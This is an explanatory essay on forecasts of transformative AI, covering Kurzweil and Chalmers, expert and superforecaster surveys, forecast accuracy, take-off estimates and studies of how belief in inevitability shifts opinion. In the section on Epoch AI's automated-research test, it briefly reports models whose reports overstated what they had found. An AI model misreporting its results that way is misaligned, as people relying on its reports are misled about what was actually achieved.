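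The evidence from computing is strong. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a dissertation on how people judge AI, Meikle (2018) repeats Kurzweil's figures that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002. At that rate, the number of transistors a dollar bought doubled about every 17 or 18 months for 34 years. Anyone who predicted that the trend would continue would have been right for decades.

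But the trend continued because people kept inventing a new technology in time to replace the old one, and they may not do so next time. Even if each replacement is likely to arrive when it is needed, a long unbroken series of them may be unlikely. Kurzweil avoids this uncertainty by making the series part of a universal law. As Fisher and Severini describe it, the law starts with the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, runs through the evolution of brains, and makes the singularity our "destiny". If the law governs the whole universe, trouble in the chip industry is little evidence against it.

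Evidence for the wider law comes largely from lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the wheel and the telephone, that get closer together towards the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Kurzweil's chart of them shows a countdown to the present, not an exponential trend. If milestones happened 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, for example, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, shrinking towards zero as the list nears today. Someone in 1826 who remembered recent events in more detail than ancient ones could have made a list whose gaps shrank towards zero at 1826. Kurzweil found the same pattern in 15 different sources, but this doesn't answer the objection if all 15 cover recent events in more detail than ancient ones.

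Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil expected the pace of progress to double in 14 years, then again in 7, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, the pace would become infinite after 28 years. Such a formula, like the similar curve in the *AI 2027* timeline model, might still describe the early years well, but it cannot be true throughout.

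Kurzweil's record as a forecaster is mixed, and his successes don't show that the trends he relied on are laws. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one beat the world champion in 1997. In one essay he wrote that his models justified confidence in exponential growth for the foreseeable future, then wrongly predicted that computers would disappear by 2009, replaced by displays that write directly onto the retina. His long-standing date for AI that can do everything a person can, 2029, looks much less far-fetched now than when he first gave it.

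### Chalmers and the "defeaters"

Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), kept the exceptions in view. The philosopher David Chalmers used "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines above it and "AI++" for machines far above it. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

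Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, meaning AI far beyond human intelligence, before too long, absent defeaters. In his premises, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones, such as a natural disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in 2009 and was unimpressed. On his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. On that reading, the argument amounts to the truism that AI++ will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers avoids this problem by defining defeaters more narrowly. For example, a fundamental limit on how far machines can improve their designs would not count as a defeater, so discovering such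 a limit would prove him wrong.

Chalmers's conclusion is therefore a conditional forecast. It holds only "absent defeaters," and his premises do not include an estimate of how likely those defeaters are. A reader who forgets this condition will misremember the argument as a proof of inevitability.

### Can inevitability hide inside a probability?

Fisher and Severini count Kurzweil and Vinge in 1983 as strong "transformationalists", who call the change inevitable, and Bostrom as a weak one, who calls it probable. They argue that this difference can be smaller than it looks, because a weak transformationalist's probabilities may come from people who hold the strong view.

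Fisher and Severini's example is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. But only 31% of the people invited to the main survey responded, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Fisher and Severini think belief in a singularity was common in this community, and that the survey presented this existing belief as scientific opinion.

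Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller acknowledged the selection problem themselves. Comparing the groups they surveyed gives some idea of how much it matters. The median respondent from conferences on AGI gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. Among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, who were not recruited through conferences, the median was 2050. Leaving out the conference-goers would therefore still have given a date around the middle of the century. The comparison is limited because only 29 of the 100 replied, and those who did may have taken AGI more seriously than the rest.

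Two other features of the survey pushed its results towards certainty. It asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which ruled out some of Chalmers's defeaters from the start. Its averages left out anybody who answered "never", as 28 of the 170 respondents did when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%.

Bostrom, however, wrote that the surveys gave too little probability to late dates, and he drew only what he called a weak conclusion, that human-level AI had a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. Fisher and Severini's summary keeps "considerably sooner" and omits "much later". They identify a way certainty could enter a probabilistic forecast, but Bostrom is a poor example of it. They also don't measure how many survey respondents took their views from Vinge or Kurzweil.

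The claim fits other writers better. In 2021 Altman called the future "unstoppable" in an essay that extended Moore's law to "everything". Fisher and Severini also criticise *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. They argue that it replaces Kurzweil's cosmic purpose with a "technology" that has a fate of its own.

### Sceptics who are certain

People have also long been confident that growth will stop. Adams recalled that John Stuart Mill's generation expected a stationary economy to follow the rise of steam, and that many of them died still expecting it.

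Fisher and Severini also divide sceptics into strong and weak, but these labels don't quite match the ones for transformationalists. A strong transformationalist is certain of an outcome, whereas many of their strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, hold that nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead. That view counts against confident predictions of failure as much as confident predictions of success.

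Other sceptics claim to know the answer. Fisher and Severini attribute to the philosopher John Searle the view that intelligence arises only from biology, so that no machine could ever have it. Even if this were correct, a machine without "real" intelligence could still design better chips than any engineer, and Good's argument depends only on that ability.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. In a passage quoted in Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI*, he explained that being able to picture a future doesn't make it likely, and gave the example of the jet packs and domed cities that people imagined in his childhood but that never arrived. This is a good warning, and the explanation effect gives it some experimental support. But computing costs had been falling for decades, which was at least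 a slight reason to believe in a singularity. Pinker's examples are also all failures, so they are as selective as a list of only successful inventions would be.

Perone himself objects that Kurzweil repeats an error described by the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that historians could discover laws of development and use them to predict the future. Perone is criticising the scientific status claimed for the predictions, not the predictions themselves. The same criticism applies to sceptics who have a law of their own. Theodore Modis, a leading critic of Kurzweil, holds that everything subject to competition eventually follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and calculated that use would level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Modis had called the forecast notional, so the error was no great failure,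 but his law did not enable him to predict where use would level off.

Economists have more specific evidence for a slowdown. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity is halving about every 13 years, so new ideas take more and more work. Progress can still keep its pace if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Moore's law held for decades, even as each doubling took more research, because companies kept hiring more researchers.

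### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend rapidly rising series, such as an index of pollution. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below 10% of the correct value. Neither everyday experience of exponential growth nor an explanation of it beforehand improved their estimates. Later researchers found the same error in judgements about debts and retirement savings.

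Meikle illustrates exponential growth with a disease that starts with one person and doubles every day. On day 27 it has infected less than 1% of the world's 7.5 billion people. A week later it has infected everyone.

He argues that this "exponential growth bias" makes people underestimate AI. The Human Genome Project shows how this could happen. In 1990 scientists set out to sequence the human genome within 15 years, though they had sequenced only about a ten-thousandth of it the year before. At that rate the work would have taken thousands of years, but they expected computers to improve, and they finished in 13. Their confidence was justified, and someone who dismissed the plan as absurd would have been showing the bias.

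But the bias misleads people only when growth really is exponential. Meikle relies partly on Kurzweil for the premise that technology progresses exponentially, so the bias can't also be used to support Kurzweil's law. It shows that doubters may have misjudged the curve but gives no evidence that the curve will continue.

In experiments published in 2006, the psychologists Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope found that people who base a prediction on a general theory can be more confident about a distant event than about a near one. On their account, distance makes people think in abstract terms and neglect details that might interfere. Their experiments did not concern AI, but the pattern resembles Vinge's confidence in an outcome whose mechanism he couldn't describe. A forecaster thinking about next year will remember delayed chips and failed training runs, but may think about 2045 only in terms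 of "accelerating progress".

The same person can have both biases, because the first affects estimates of quantity and the second affects certainty. Somebody might greatly underestimate what AI will do by 2030 and still be far too sure about what it will do by 2100. To correct both errors, they would raise their estimate for 2030 and widen their range of possibilities for 2100, without necessarily moving the middle of that range.

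### Exponential or S-curve?

The Wagenaar and Sagaria experiments had a correct answer because the experimenters chose the formula. Forecasters of technology don't know the formula and can't work it out from early data. The table shows three invented series. Each starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but two are S-curves with different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 |
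|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,294 |

If measurements can be wrong by 10%, nobody could tell the three series apart in year 6, yet their values for year 20 are about 1,000, 91,000 and one million. Kurzweil and Modis can look at the same data and disagree in just this way. Fisher and Severini report Kurzweil's reply that he and Modis differ only over how long the curves will take to level off. That is true, but in the table this difference changes the year 20 value a thousandfold.

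An S-curve of this standard kind, known as a logistic curve, does give some warning. Its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has reached:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − level / ceiling)

Growth is 10% slower than at the start when the level reaches 10% of the ceiling, and half as fast when it reaches 50%. So if growth has slowed by less than 10%, the level is still below a tenth of the ceiling and can rise at least tenfold, or a little more than three doublings.

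### What recent trends support

In March 2025, METR reported that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its later measurements, including its November 2026 estimate for Anthropic, suggest that the pace has increased. If the trend follows an S-curve, AI was not yet near the top. Three more doublings at the original pace would take 21 months, so these figures give good reason to expect considerable further progress over the next year or two.

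They are much weaker support for any claim about the 2030s. The formula can't predict a sudden stop, such as one caused by a war that cuts off the supply of chips. Naam's doubts about whether test results carry over to real work also apply to this trend.

Acceleration does not prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, either. If progress follows Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, it will also speed up for a while when a new method takes over from an old one. In 2024, companies began training AI to reason at length before answering, which could have caused such a temporary speedup. To tell this from an explosion, forecasters would have to see whether progress keeps accelerating after the gains from the new method run out.

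The trend has also depended on rapidly growing spending on chips and researchers, which cannot grow faster than the economy forever. When spending levels off, progress should slow unless AI can supply enough of the extra research effort itself. In that case, progress could continue at the same pace or faster, as Good expected.

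## Do forecasts of transformative AI show the bias?

AI researchers' forecasts of transformative AI differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. Horizon bias would lead forecasters to expect progress too soon, but on short-term questions that have since been resolved, experts and superforecasters usually underestimated progress. Forecasts of a fast take-off are harder to assess because there is much less relevant evidence.

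### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave to the autumn 2023 survey. All had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

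The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of mastering every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of mastering every occupation by 2116. The newest results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, show a smaller gap. AI Impacts published them in September 2026, but they date from December 2024.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
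| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every or nearly every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar beliefs, and the questions probably caused most of the difference.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who judged occupations had to first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that machines would take over late. This may have brought specific obstacles to mind, as in the unpacking described earlier. Some people may also have ignored the instructions and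 estimated when employers would actually replace their staff. If so, they answered a different question, and their later date does not contradict the earlier one.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 shows that nobody should treat either date as a precise summary of what researchers believe, but it doesn't show which date is closer to the truth. A campaigner who quotes only 2047 and a sceptic who quotes only 2116 are both leaving out the survey result that doesn't suit them.

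### Dates and probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of an event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The chance of machines that can do every task reached 50% after 17 years in the first group's forecasts and after 34 years in the second group's.

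One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that it will reach 90%, while asking about the next ten years does not. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The 2047 date therefore combines the answers of two groups that differed by 17 years.

This effect does not appear in every survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the two forms of the question. But the people who gave dates could not answer "never". In a separate question that allowed that answer, the AI researchers gave "never" an average probability of 29%, a doubt that would be missing from a survey that accepts only dates.

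The 750,000-fold wording effect from the first section concerns the size of the risk from AI, not AI's arrival. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates gave far lower estimates of the risk when they saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be less swayed, but nobody has shown this.

The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. They fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Averaging can also hide overconfidence. If half of the respondents are certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and the rest are certain that it never will, the average forecast is a 50% chance by 2030, which looks cautious even though every respondent is certain.

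### Who answers the newest surveys

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for its 2024 survey, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the field's true median is earlier than 2042.

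In October 2026 the website Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller poll of 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have thought both that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years and that it required a breakthrough. They either expected the breakthrough within five years or gave contradictory answers.

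The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050. Such a system should arrive before machines that can do every task, because it would not have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. Yet the panel's date is eight years later than the one in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The panel includes economists and policy specialists, which may explain some of the difference.

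The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 was the median date if that happened. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

### Predictions from before modern AI

People rarely develop good judgement without feedback, and forecasters of AGI get almost none. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises an earlier study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of predictions about when AI would match people. The predicted dates varied widely and did not converge over time, and experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions.

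Some cases show how hard it was to know which forecasters to trust. The scientists who proposed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which founded AI as a field, expected substantial progress in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues think this forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available, yet it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised AI researchers, proved much more perceptive about the difficulties they faced. Volunteers who assessed the predictions in one of Kurzweil's books found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate.

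This history is a good reason to give little weight to any one person's predicted date for AGI. It is weak evidence that AGI is far away, because scattered predictions can be too late as well as too early. The predictions also predate the measurements of AI performance that forecasters use today.

### Short-term forecasts and what happened

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on existential risks. Participants last updated their forecasts in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's first results on their accuracy, published in September 2025, showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three standard tests, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

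The superforecasters and AI experts were also surprised by AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025.

The institute's newer panel made similar errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a difficult programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A comment on the post cautions that the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them.

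Errors in the other direction are easy to find among public figures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions, with one success and four failures so far. The table combines some of these grades with results from the tournament and the panel.

| Prediction | Made by | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% and 8.6% chances of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters and AI experts | AI reached the standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
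| 33% on the programming test by the end of 2030 | Median panel expert | A model reached it about five years early | Too slow |
| AI completes 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Median panel expert | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Probably too slow |
| Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Did not happen | Too fast |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Did not happen | Too fast |
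| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Did not happen in time | Too fast |

The ledger consists of the "loudest" predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Some of the failed predictions may have been wrong only about timing. By September 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some research staff at leading AI companies were delegating all of their coding to AI.

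Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders expected slightly too much, since what they promised in six months usually took between six and 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result suits his position, although he also reports that his own forecasts were too slow.

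These errors are correlated. If AI as a whole improves faster than a forecaster expects, the forecaster will underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and reading at the same time. Five misses of this kind are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones, and they do not prove that the same people's forecasts for the 2030s will also be too slow.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress predicted AI's test scores more accurately but were still wrong about some of the effects. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey whose typical participant expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. The participants' combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the same survey and found that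 participants with short timelines were about as accurate as those with long ones, so we can't use one year's accuracy to decide whose date for AGI to believe.

### A correct forecast for the wrong reason

In late summer 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its report, *Wave 2* (2025), gives the experts' median estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

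AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which makes the forecast of 20% by 2030 look much too low. But for this question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be "no", and the experts' 10% forecast for that year will count as too high, even though AI progressed faster than most of them expected.

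The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he put the chance at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Some of the panel's low answers for 2030 may also reflect the rules, so they are imperfect evidence of what panellists thought AI could do. Other low answers were plainly about AI itself, as several sceptical panellists wrote that current methods could not produce the deep conceptual breakthroughs that such problems require.

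### How timelines moved

Researchers' timelines have sometimes lengthened. A group who answered AI Impacts' first survey in 2016 gave their forecasts again in 2019. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. It moved 14 years later in three years, as it might if AGI always seemed at least as far away as before.

The large change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer. They had good reason to revise their views, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys, but the size of the change is harder to justify. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and those dates moved only one year closer on average, with eleven moving further away. Part of the difference is arithmetical, because an achievement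 expected in five years cannot move 13 years closer. But the difference still suggests that researchers' general impression of AI changed more than their detailed expectations did.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in the 2030s. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. If they had treated early AGI as certain, they would have had no reason to revise their dates in both directions.

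The Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed its forecasts more slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its members judged how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is at level 8, and agriculture is at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. By spring 2026 the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or above, the closest the question comes to transformative AI. That is a substantial probability, but it is far from a belief that the outcome is inevitable.

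The panel may still have been reacting too little. When the spring survey opened, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. METR had found that task length at an easier standard, 50% reliability, doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours after about 2.4 doublings, around September 2027. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The experts were therefore expecting a marked slowdown. Within three weeks of the survey opening, METR measured a model at just over three hours with 80% reliability, which brings the projected date forward to early 2027.

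Progress could still slow, and success on METR's tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Forecasters who doubt that it will carry over can reasonably revise their AGI estimates less than their estimates of test scores. They would still have to explain why they expected progress on the tests to slow.

### Forecasts of take-off

Researchers' opinions about take-off have hardly changed. In AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median estimate was a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines mastering every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected such machines became 14 years earlier.

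The estimates could reasonably have stayed the same, since earlier arrival is not evidence of what happens afterwards. The unchanged round numbers might also mean that most respondents had not thought much about the question. Either way, a typical researcher in 2023 thought a very fast take-off was unlikely and a slower acceleration likely.

The language of inevitability is more common in conversation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that all but two interviewees were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research, though they disagreed greatly about its timing and speed. People can discuss a hypothesis without believing it, so the interviews do not show that these researchers were certain.

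METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would soon become about three times as fast, so that six years' worth of advances would take two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the median answers as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects, so the forecasters still thought that a threefold acceleration would probably not follow.

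Evidence from AI companies has since made some acceleration more plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, though this estimate is probably too high. In comparisons of decisions about what research to do next, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power spent on running AI for coding grew a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures use, which can grow much faster than the benefit.

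### Proofs and training methods

Two kinds of result from late 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) describes how he found it with Claude, the company's AI. He released the proof in a form that a computer can check step by step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

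A month earlier, Epoch AI had published a much less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It had asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, and their reports overstated what they had found.

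The proofs are most relevant to forecasts of AI's ability in mathematics. In 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem of this kind by about 2050. In mid-2026, the 17 forecasters on a Metaculus (2024) question gave a median date of December 2035 for AI to solve a Millennium problem independently and publish the proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may not count as independent. But it greatly weakens the argument that current methods cannot contribute to deep mathematics. It is also some evidence for earlier AGI, though not for machines that can do every occupation, since many involve physical work.

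Epoch AI's test is relevant to take-off. An intelligence explosion requires AI to find better ways of building AI, and mathematical talent may not be enough for this. A proof checker can quickly and cheaply verify the work of thousands of AI agents, but AI researchers have to run expensive experiments, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new method helps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* presents AI research as better suited to automation, since it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. But it also notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

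One test involving one invention cannot rule out a fast take-off. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are hard to interpret. AI can also speed up research without inventing anything, by writing code and running experiments for people who have the ideas. That would fit METR's estimate that AI's help had roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. The test is stronger evidence that AI cannot yet replace AI researchers than that it will not do so in 2027 or 2028.

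### Other explanations for confidence

Some groups sound confident because of who belongs to them. Epoch AI describes the typical participant in the 2025 forecasting survey as a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040 and fears terrible consequences. People who already think AGI is near are more likely to join such a survey. Forecasts also differ by background among published researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others.

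Company leaders may also predict early dates because they need investors, and investors prefer a breakthrough that is close. In a 2026 study, AI specialists predicted more economic growth from AI than economists, superforecasters and the public, whose median growth forecasts did not exceed 4% a year even if AI progressed rapidly. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, suspects that the specialists were "talking their own book". A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong. Todd's comparison suggests that listeners should have added up to a year to the leaders' dates rather than ignored them.

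Company leaders may also know things that outsiders do not. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and its partners were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited this statement, while those who gave low ones ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Mayland treated Hassabis's statement as his most important evidence, which is largely why his 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median. An AI system did solve the Navier–Stokes problem 20 months after Hassabis spoke, but it was OpenAI's rather than DeepMind's.

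Outsiders usually cannot check insiders' unpublished knowledge in advance. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Clark has seen unpublished results and has a financial interest in the company, and both could have influenced his forecast.

Good evidence best explains forecasters' confidence about the near future. A forecaster who is nearly certain that AI will complete eight-hour programming tasks by 2030 can point to years of measurements. Those measurements give much less support to near-certainty about AGI by 2030 or a take-off within months. People who agreed about test scores in 2025, and predicted them equally well, still disagreed by decades about what would follow.

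## What does belief in inevitability do to opinion and policy?

Believing that a future is inevitable can change what people think and do, even if the belief is wrong. In experiments, people often viewed a political outcome more favourably when they thought it was coming, even if they had disliked it before. The experiments did not measure forecasts or test attitudes to technology. The belief also affects AI more directly, because a company that expects its rivals to build a powerful system has a reason to build one too, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

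### Approving of what seems likely

Anticipatory rationalization, the tendency to like what one expects to happen, is hard to distinguish from wishful thinking, the tendency to expect what one wants. Earlier studies found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between how likely people thought events were and how much they wanted them, but either could have caused the other. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) separated the two by changing only how likely an outcome seemed.

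In the week before the US presidential election of November 2000, researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The five versions of the forecast ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore (51% to 43%) to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

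Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher when each seemed likelier to win. Democrats did the same, though the effect was weaker for Bush. The 88 people who supported neither party showed no significant change. This counts against the idea that people were simply following the crowd, because uncommitted voters should have been the easiest to sway.

In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or very small. Students rated large changes, including rises, more favourably when they seemed likelier. They still preferred cuts to rises, and when a large rise seemed likelier they opposed it less but did not support it. Likelihood made no difference to ratings of small changes.

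An experiment published in 1991 failed to find anticipatory rationalization. Kay and colleagues suggest that the events it used, such as more expensive tickets for sports matches, did not matter enough to the student participants. If so, the effect should be strongest among people who expect AI to change their own lives.

### Certain or merely likely?

People may respond quite differently to a change that is certain than to one that is only likely. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) tested this with restrictions on drivers. In psychology, "reactance" means valuing a freedom more because someone threatens it.

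In the first study, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told it was certain were more favourable to lower limits. Those told it was only likely were less favourable, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

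In the second study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who read that a US ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still reject the ban said that doing so mattered more, even when they were told that the chance of rejection was quite small. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India, which suggests that people were not simply inferring that a law certain to take effect must be sensible.

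The groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second. The results also do not fit well with the earlier ones, in which approval rose steadily as an outcome became more likely. The difference may arise because a ban, unlike an election, takes away something people already do. But a rise in fees is also an imposition, so this explanation is incomplete.

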